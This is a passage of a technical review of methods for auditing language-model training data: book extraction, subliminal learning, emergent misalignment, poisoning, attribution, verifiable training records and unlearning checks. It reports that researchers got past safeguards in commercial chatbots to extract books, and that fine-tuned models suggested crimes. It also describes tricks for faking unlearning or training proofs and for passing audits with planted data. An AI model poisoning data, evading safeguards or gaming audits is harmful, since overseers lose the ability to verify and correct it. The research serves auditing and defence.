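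The standard measure takes 100 tokens of a document, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. This yields only a yes or a no. A finer measure, which requires the model's probabilities, calculates how likely the model is to produce the second half:

probability of the passage = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

where each p is the probability of the correct next token. The product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, the result would be only 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted at 0.1% or more, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

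Zhang and colleagues explain why a long match is such strong evidence. If all plausible continuations were equally likely, the chance of a false positive would be roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If each word in a 50-word continuation had only two plausible choices, there would be about 10¹⁵ possible continuations. Someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the right passage by luck. This argument fails for text with an obvious continuation, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and for text that the prompt itself contains.

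Cooper and colleagues checked this with four books published after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in the book they describe in detail came within a factor of a trillion of their threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only parts of a book of essays that it reproduced were widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Extraction therefore shows that the words were in the training data, but not which copy the developer used.

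### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and that several developers used for training. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated how much of its text fell in passages that a model would reproduce with at least a given probability. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who has sued Meta over its use of his books. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

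| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

The researchers also got Llama 3.1 70B to generate nearly the whole of *Harry Potter* in order. Yet its extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. Averages like this are a poor guide to how much of any one book a model has memorised, though developers have cited them as evidence that memorisation is rare.

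Exact matching also misses passages that a model reproduces with a few small changes. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives an example in which the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a version within five edits was 86%. It also reports that the risk of near-verbatim extraction was generally higher for larger models.

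### Books in commercial systems

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried 13 books on four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and in the right order, then divided the total by the book's length. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

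| System | Share of the book | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers had to get past safeguards in Claude and GPT-4.1, but not in the other two. Each figure comes from a single run, with different settings for each system, so the table is not a valid ranking of the systems by risk. Claude also reproduced at least 94% of three other books, one of them still in copyright. Most runs on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, but even a small share can be a lot of text. Grok reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, which came to about 3,700 words.

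A control test on a novel published in July 2025, after all four systems' training data ended, extracted nothing. GPT-4.1's continuation of *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters and events but no qualifying passages. A model can learn a plot from fan pages, so reproducing the plot is much weaker evidence of training on the book than reproducing the author's sentences.

### Matching outputs to an open corpus

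When a developer publishes its training data, an auditor can take a model's output and search the data for its source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Allen Institute's open models. It finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the data, retrieves the documents that contain them, and ranks those documents with BM25.

The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, each comparison rules out half of the remaining positions, so finding a phrase among four trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons.

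Small edits to a text can hide its true source from a tracing tool. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the match into short fragments shared by many files, and the true source no longer ranked first. OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method on a 100-point measure of how highly the true source ranked.

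Even an exact match does not prove influence. If a model writes "Paris is the capital of France", the search may return thousands of pages that each made little difference, and miss others that word the fact differently. The influence of a matching page can then be tested by retraining or estimated. A match does show that the words were in the data, so a developer could use the same kind of index privately to answer a publisher's enquiry.

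### When the search finds nothing

A long extracted passage, or a marker that stands out from its unpublished alternatives, is good evidence that a developer used the text, but finding neither is only weak evidence that the developer didn't. *Sandman Slim* is in Books3, and several of the 14 models that Cooper and colleagues tested were trained on that collection, yet they extracted no more than 0.4% of the novel from any model at any threshold they report. Someone relying on extraction alone might have concluded that no developer had used the book.

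A refusal is evidence about a model's safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the text is in the model's weights. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but the later chapters may still be in its weights. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can bring out verbatim recall of books in commercial models.

Failing to find a marker would tell a publisher more if it knew how often the test succeeds on that model. The developer could measure this by planting its own random strings in the training data at known rates, then checking how many times a string must be repeated for the test to detect it in the finished model.

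## Tracing unwanted behaviour to training data that looks harmless

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data knows which examples it used, so it does not need to test from outside whether a document was in the training set. Its staff can read every example, but this may not reveal what the model will learn, because researchers have found that models can pick up behaviour from data with no visible connection to it.

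### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through data that never mentions the trait, an effect called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They:

1. instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers;
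2. discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators;
3. fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers;
4. asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before fine-tuning, a Qwen model with seven billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to a question about animals. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers with Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and up to 97.9% with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The effect can also spread to other questions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of an owl-loving teacher brought up owls in answers to everyday questions.

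*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a simple geometric explanation for teachers whose preference comes from changed weights. Let t be the change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and s the change that training on the numbers makes to the student. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

|s − t|² − |t|² = |s|² − 2 s·t

where s·t means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the teacher differs from the starting model by 0.1 in one weight, and the numbers move the student by 0.02 in that weight and 0.05 in another. The squared distance falls from 0.01 to 0.0089. The student has moved towards the teacher, and the part of its change that lies along t tends to strengthen the teacher's preference.

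### How much a shared starting model matters

This explanation depends on the student and teacher having the same starting weights, because the same change could have a quite different effect in another model. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on Pythia models with 160 million weights, comparing each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

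| What teacher and student shared | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order of pretraining data | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the rise, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. A shared start is therefore not necessary, but transfer was usually far weaker without it. Many of the strongest results between different Pythia models also came after long training that made the students worse at predicting ordinary text.

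Tang and colleagues then replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%. Comparing a suspicious dataset with numbers from an unbiased model might therefore expose the bias in some cases and miss it in others.

Nief and colleagues consider the effect a fragile by-product of LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, so LoRA is not essential. The fragility still matters for testing. The student that reached 50.4% had trained with Qwen's default system prompt. When Nief and colleagues removed this prompt, the student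 mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers, so an auditor who tested it without the prompt could easily have missed the preference.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Some datasets contain a visible fault whose consequences are hard to predict. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment.

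In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced this result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

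Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and would be harder for a reviewer to notice.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active in every misaligned model. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthened this imitation because it makes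 wrong answers more likely. If so, the cause lies partly in the pretraining data, and a company that bought the model and fine-tuned it could not find that part by reading its own examples.

The researchers also mixed good and bad answers in the training data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% were bad, although the model's answers to the 44 questions still showed nothing wrong.

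### Deliberate tampering

These effects arose without anyone trying to hide them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that compromising a model takes roughly the same number of tampered documents even as models and datasets grow. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data can give poisoned data an effect it did not have alone. A company therefore cannot judge its risk from the percentage of bad examples in a dataset.

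### Tracing a concept instead of a sentence

If reading the data does not reveal the cause, a company can use training data attribution to work backwards from the behaviour. Standard influence functions usually start from one test sentence, which may contain much that is irrelevant to the behaviour. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fine-tuned model that responded to a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. The standard method traced this answer to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

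In Concept Influence, the auditor represents a concept, such as malice, as a direction v in the model's activations, which may be a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The strength of the concept in a text is v·a, where a is the model's activations on that text. The method then applies the usual influence formula, but replaces the gradient of the test sentence's loss with the gradient of v·a. This estimates how much each training example strengthened the concept, whatever words the model used to express it.

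Two approximations avoid computing gradients:

- Vector Filter scores a training answer by v·a.
- Projection Difference subtracts the score of the answer that the model would have given before fine-tuning.

Suppose one training answer scores 3 for malice, but the model's own answer to the same prompt already scores 2.5. Another training answer scores 2, and the model's own answer to that prompt scores 0. Vector Filter ranks the first training answer higher, but Projection Difference ranks the second higher because learning it would change the model more.

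On 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and standard influence functions took 1,161. Projection Difference took 142 seconds. Vector Filter, the simplest approximation, took 57 seconds and was the only one more than 20 times faster than Concept Influence.

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half made up of malicious opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or maths mistakes. They removed the examples that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and had another model score its answers for malice. Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four. The approximations often matched the standard method when the training data resembled the behaviour, as malicious opinions do. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

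That is a serious weakness here, because a reviewer would also overlook a cause like maths mistakes. The fast methods look for training text in which the concept is already active, so they work best when the data looks suspicious anyway.

These methods may still help with ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, roughly 2% to 3% of which are toxic. Training on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8.

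### Deleting the examples that attribution identifies

Attribution can identify influential examples even when deleting them only slightly reduces the unwanted behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Olmo 3 with seven billion weights on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. Afterwards, about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the data made almost no difference. Removing the 20% that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%.

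The ranking was therefore informative, but the remaining data could still teach the behaviour. Even a random 5% of the examples produced about as much misalignment as the full set. Rankings from other models were less effective, so a company could not safely reuse a list of bad examples compiled for a different model. Paulo and colleagues also found no convincing explanation of why some examples mattered more than others.

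In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained the model.

| How they chose the examples | Share of the risky advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | None | 18.7% |
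| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| A probe for the behaviour in the model's activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Another AI model that read each example | 97% | 0% |

Reading the training data worked best because the bad advice was recognisable as bad. In the experiment on career advice, every example was bad, and influence functions ranked them better than a safety classifier did. Attribution may therefore be most useful after a reviewer has removed the obvious problems.

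Rosser and Lee then tried to remove broader habits, such as presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid, from a model fine-tuned on 25,000 general examples. Removing the 10% or 25% of examples that any method ranked highest rarely reduced a habit more than removing the same number at random. The main exception was refusing harmful requests. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such phrases less. When they deleted the bold formatting from the training answers, the model still used bold as often as before.

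Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of these habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in mid-training as part of a general assistant character, which almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring out. They used a small sample of the data and a simplified training procedure, so filtering might work better in a full run.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

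In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to act on an influence ranking: deleting an example, doubling its weight in training, and rewriting its answer while keeping the question. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on whether a model admits that a question has no reliable answer. They then changed 2.5% of the data and retrained four models with one to seven billion weights.

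Deletion and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the formula's prediction. Rewriting the selected answers reliably made the models more or less willing to admit ignorance, depending on the new answers, and had a larger effect than rewriting randomly chosen ones.

They repeated the comparison for refusals of harmful requests in the largest model. On one benchmark of disguised harmful requests, where a higher score is safer, the model trained on the unchanged data scored 0.792.

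| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Ranked most helpful to refusal | Ranked most harmful to refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Rewriting the "helpful" examples to encourage refusal brought this improvement, but it also made the model refuse too many harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, lowering its score on them from 0.516 to 0.252. The last row should also concern anyone who screens data, because bad answers to a random 2.5% of the questions did almost as much damage on this benchmark as bad answers to carefully chosen ones.

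Rewriting a training example shows where new training will have the most effect. This helps with repairing a model but does not prove that the original example caused the fault. A repair may not require finding the cause. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. They warn that other kinds of misbehaviour may be harder to reverse.

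### Screening fine-tuning data in practice

A company can use another model to read all its fine-tuning data and remove visible faults. That model should check whether each answer is correct as well as whether it is dangerous, since ordinary bad advice was enough to cause emergent misalignment. Data that passes this screening may still be harmful, because a bias like the preference for wolves may not be visible in the text. If a model wrote the data, the company should therefore also find out which model it was and what instructions it had.

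Once someone has noticed unwanted behaviour, attribution can identify training examples that may have caused it. The company can test these by retraining the model without them and comparing it with a model retrained without the same number of random examples. If both removals have the same effect, the cause may be spread across the dataset or lie in the supplier's earlier training.

The company must know which behaviour to investigate before it can start attribution, so it also has to test the model before and after fine-tuning. The tests should use the system prompt that the model will have in customers' conversations and include subjects far from the fine-tuning data.

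## Records and proofs made during training

Tests on a finished model have to infer its training data from its behaviour. A developer can make much of this inference unnecessary by recording training as it happens, in a form that outsiders can check later. These records matter most when a developer claims not to have trained on certain data, such as customer records, because no test on the finished model can establish that the data wasn't used.

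### Hashes and commitments

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash, often 256 bits long. Changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its dataset before training, it cannot later pass off a different dataset as the original.

A plain hash can reveal too much, since the *Courier* could hash its own article and look for a match. A commitment avoids this by mixing a secret random number into the data before hashing. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026), a commitment must reveal nothing about the data, and the developer must not be able to open it later to show different data.

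A Merkle tree summarizes a whole dataset in one short hash. To build it, the developer hashes each document, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash remains. A billion documents take 30 rounds of pairing, so the developer can prove that one document belongs to the dataset by revealing that document and about 30 hashes.

However, a developer could commit to one dataset and train on another. It still needs evidence that connects the committed data to the weights.

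### Proof of learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed a training log that could settle disputes over who trained a model. The log contains the weights at regular intervals, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. As with the logs in the forging experiments, a verifier repeats some of the training and accepts the result if it lands close enough to the recorded weights. The verifier chooses the permitted distance δ so that

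error from honest replay < δ ≪ distance between separate training runs

Someone who steals only the finished weights has no intermediate ones, and inventing a convincing series was supposed to take at least as much computation as training. Several later papers, including *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), describe ways around this. For example, the thief can choose supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the stolen ones, or construct data whose gradients push the weights towards them.

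A data audit also has to deal with a different kind of cheating, in which a developer who has done all the computation and owns the model wants to hide some of the data.

### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a proof of training data as a protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In their version, the developer hands over the data, the code and a series of checkpoints.

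To stop the developer from searching for a false dataset that leads to the same weights, they derive the random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(last document), r)

H is a hash function, and r is a number that the developer may choose so that it can run several experiments. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document changes both. The developer can therefore no longer pick convenient batches, which it would need to do to forge data.

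The developer might also invent checkpoints without doing the training. Choi and colleagues detect this from a temporary kind of overfitting. They measure how well a checkpoint has memorised a document d as

M(d) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d

Suppose the average held-out loss is 3.2 at two consecutive checkpoints, while the loss on d falls from 3.2 to 3.0. M(d) then rises from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the model trained on d between the two. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models with up to a billion weights, memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on it, then faded. Fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones lacked these peaks. The memorisation peaks were clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

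A verifier can run these tests on 1% of the documents in each segment, using about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Detecting secret additions is harder and requires replay, which that figure excludes. If a developer trains on everything it declared plus some undeclared books, the declared documents still show the expected peaks, and the verifier doesn't know which other documents to test. Replaying the right segment can expose the addition. In one test, Choi and colleagues added computer code amounting to 5% of a segment, and the replayed weights visibly differed from the reported ones. But they acknowledge that modest additions to a few segments would go undetected, so their protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

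The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model generates its training data during training, so the developer cannot hash it beforehand. The verifier must also see the developer's data, weights and code, which few commercial developers would allow without strict safeguards.

### Replaying a random sample

A verifier who replays training has to tolerate rounding differences between chips without leaving room for cheating. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) controls the arithmetic so that different chips give the same result. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a system for companies that pay a provider to fine-tune a model, instead allows differences within a measured range. Before the job starts, the company runs the agreed procedure on several types of chip and records how far the gradients differ. Verifiers later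 replay random intervals of the training and reject any whose gradients fall outside that range.

OVIG caught every attack tested, including one by a provider that knew the rule and kept its changes within the permitted range. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest intervals. The checks added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. Because random checks miss some cheating, the provider also pays a deposit that it forfeits if caught.

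The provider must commit to its records before it learns which segments the verifiers will replay. *SciCheck* (2026) bases the selection on a number that does not yet exist when the provider commits, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain. It selects segments after each pass through the data, so the provider can save storage by deleting the checkpoints that aren't needed to replay them.

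### Zero-knowledge proofs

Anyone who replays the training steps sees the data. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a statement without revealing anything beyond its truth. For example, a developer could prove that it has a dataset matching one commitment, and that the agreed training procedure turns that dataset into weights matching another.

To prove this, software first rewrites the training calculation as equations in whole-number arithmetic. Most of the computation in a neural network is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the product is a long sum. A method called sumcheck verifies a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20. In each round the verifier sends a random number and the developer must answer consistently, which a cheating developer would almost certainly fail to do. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, such as exponentials,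 the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in an agreed table.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the time and memory these proofs require. Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is slow. AI chips are fast because they use numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems need about 256. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, including the gradients. For one step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with seven billion weights, the proof software allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, processing one layer at a time.

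For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one LoRA step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. A run of 1,000 steps that normally takes a few minutes would need one and a half to three days of proving. Proofs of full training have mostly covered far smaller networks. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reduced proving time to less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, but the largest Olmo 3 model has 3,200 times as many.

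*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a result about the finished model instead of its training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on it. In tests of the main operations, this took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, however long they had been trained. The proof can confirm a benchmark score for a model whose weights are secret. It doesn't show which data the developer used, and an auditor who treats a low loss as a sign that the text was in the training data faces the usual problems of membership inference.

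### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine a continuous record with occasional replay. Their software runs next to the training program on the developer's computers and produces a certificate that others can check without repeating the training. It works as follows:

1. Before training, it records hashes of the starting weights and of the training program.
2. Before each step, it records a fingerprint of the weights, a hash of the optimiser's internal state (such as the running averages in AdamW) and hashes of the batch.
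3. After the step, it records the new weights and optimiser state in the same way.
4. It uses a hash of these records to decide whether to replay the step. If so, it repeats the calculation and compares the results.
5. It signs the record together with a hash of the previous one, then moves on to a new signing key.

The last step links the records into a chain, so altering or removing an old record breaks its link to the next. Nobody can sign a replacement because the software has already discarded the key.

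Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first shrinks each weight matrix by multiplying it by a fixed, narrow matrix. Suppose a row contains the weights 5 and 10 and the fixed matrix is the column (0.6, 0.8). The result is 5 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.8 = 11. Changing only the first weight to 9 would give 13.4, and so a different hash. To keep the result at 11, a cheat would also have to change the second weight to 7. Liu and Sharma prove that, in general, a change that leaves the result unchanged must alter many weights, which makes it easier to catch with spot checks.

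The batch hashes let others look for a particular text. For every run of L tokens, the software calculates

(t₁aᴸ⁻¹ + t₂aᴸ⁻² + … + t_L) mod p

where each t is a token's number, a is a fixed base, p is a large prime and "mod p" means the remainder after dividing by p. With a = 10 and p = 97, the tokens 3, 5 and 2 give 352 mod 97 = 61. A benchmark's creators can do the same calculation for their questions and search the certificate for matches. Rewording a question would defeat the search, and a match would not show which copy of a text the developer used.

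For a model with 2.02 billion weights on two graphics chips, the software increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that rate, a ten-day run would take at most 11.9 days. The overhead is lowest when training is spread over several chips, because the software can do much of its work while the chips exchange data. Liu and Sharma have not tested it on models with more than about two billion weights.

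#### How much cheating the spot checks catch

In these tests, the software replayed 1% of steps. As a simplification, suppose it chooses steps independently and a replay always exposes a false step. Then the chance that k false steps all go undetected is 0.99ᵏ, which is 99% for one false step and about 5% for 300.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of secret data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, but they spread that data evenly over the run. A developer could instead put it all into one step, which at OLMo 2's batch size has room for about 2,000 news articles. The spot checks would probably miss that step, since catching it even half the time would require replaying half of the run. The model might not learn much from a single step, but a claim that no customer record went into training would still be false.

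#### What the certificate covers

If the developer releases the training data and the weights, outsiders can check that the declared data produced the model, and search the data for texts that the developer says it used or left out. If it releases only the weights, they can check that given evaluation texts were not in the training data, but not what the data contained. If it offers only an interface for queries, the certificate doesn't let them check any of this.

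The guarantee also depends on the program that signs the records. The developer controls the computers it runs on and has an obvious motive to tamper with it. In their mathematical proofs, Liu and Sharma assume that a cryptographic proof protects this program. To make the working version fast, they instead hide the program's code and keys in a deliberately obscure virtual machine and assume that the developer cannot copy, change or imitate it. The low overheads apply to this version, whose protection a determined developer might be able to break.

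| Method | Largest test | Added cost | Main thing to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion weights | 1.3% for the statistical tests, plus any replay | A verifier who sees the data and weights |
| Su and colleagues | Fine-tuning of Qwen3 and other models | 14.3% more computation | A majority of the verifiers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | LoRA, 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times the training time | Cryptography |
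| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | The signing program |

### Correct proofs about misleading data

Even a perfect proof covers only the data the developer supplied. Luck and colleagues give the example of an insurer that profits from denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the insurer's model is accurate, and the insurer knows in advance which cases the audit will use. It puts those cases in the training data with the right answers, adds slightly altered copies of each marked "deny", and follows the agreed training procedure exactly. Its proofs of correct training and of accuracy on the audit cases are both valid, but the model denies almost everyone else. In one of the researchers' experiments, a model passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on new cases from the same source.

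Standard statistical comparisons between the training and audit data did not reveal the trick, because the insurer could add extra copies of the audit cases until the two sets looked alike. Six of the nine published certification schemes the researchers examined were at least partly vulnerable. Most of their experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and their results for neural networks are preliminary. But the logical gap doesn't depend on the type of model.

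A good remedy for accuracy is for the auditor to draw fresh cases only after the developer has committed to the model. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and passes any model that gets no more than 7% of 10,000 fresh cases wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% would then pass less than once in a thousand audits.

Claims about the training data are harder to secure, because the developer chooses that data. It could train on another model's paraphrase of a novel, then produce an accurate record showing that the novel's text was absent. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, suggest committing to a list of sources and licences as well as the data. This would stop a developer from changing the list later, but the licences on it could still be false. Luck and colleagues suggest that the people who supply training data could sign each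 record in it, so that the developer can prove where each one came from. They leave open how to do this efficiently.

A record of fine-tuning is also limited because it does not cover how the starting model was trained. If a supplier trained that model without records, the company that fine-tunes it can prove only what it added.

### Proving that data has been deleted

People who ask a developer to remove their data from a model (machine unlearning) need evidence that the model itself has changed, because deleting the data file does not change the model's weights.

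A provider can fake the results of tests that query a model to see whether it still responds to deleted data as it would to training data, because the provider controls the answers. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built a fake deletion service for image classifiers. When asked to delete particular pictures, the service left the model unchanged and added a filter that recognised those pictures and returned confidence scores taken from similar pictures the model had never trained on. Tests on outputs accepted this as real unlearning 97.7% of the time. When asked to delete a whole category, the service changed only the model's last layer and passed 97.0% of the time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, had already designed two ways for a provider to pass such checks while keeping what the model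 had learned.

Zhou and colleagues propose comparing the model's internal activations before and after the supposed deletion. If the activations for the deleted pictures have changed much more than those for similar pictures that stayed in the data, the provider has probably altered the model. This method rejected at least 99.5% of the fake deletions. It requires both versions of the model and a trustworthy way to record their activations. Even then, a large change does not prove that the model now matches one trained without the pictures.

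*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven unlearning methods for language models and found that none could make the model forget the data, keep it useful, resist membership inference and give users verifiable evidence of deletion all at once. It proposes training a detectable signal into the model after unlearning. The signal could show that the provider had processed the deletion request, but because the provider adds it deliberately, it seems weak evidence that the data's influence is gone.

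Stronger evidence comes from the unlearning procedure, and Thudi and colleagues argued that unlearning should be defined by how it is done. In *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), the provider keeps hashed lists of the training records and the deleted records, and proves that it updated the model and both lists correctly. In *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the provider retrains without the deleted records and gives a new zero-knowledge proof of training. Verifiable random numbers determine the batches, so the provider cannot select examples that imitate the deleted ones. Proving one training step took 0.94 seconds for a network with only four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs.

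Such a proof shows that the new weights came from training without the listed records. It doesn't show that the provider has destroyed the old model, or that customers' queries now go to the new one. Also, if the *Courier* had its copy of the news agency story removed, the model could still learn the same sentences from 39 near-duplicates. Wang and colleagues' method can flag remaining examples whose gradients closely resemble those of a deleted one, but removing them might infringe the rights of whoever supplied them.

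### Models trained without records

If a developer trained a model without making a commitment, it cannot add one retroactively. It can still write a log, but a verifier has no assurance that the log describes what happened. A fingerprint of the finished weights would identify the model from now on, but it would not reveal anything about the training data.

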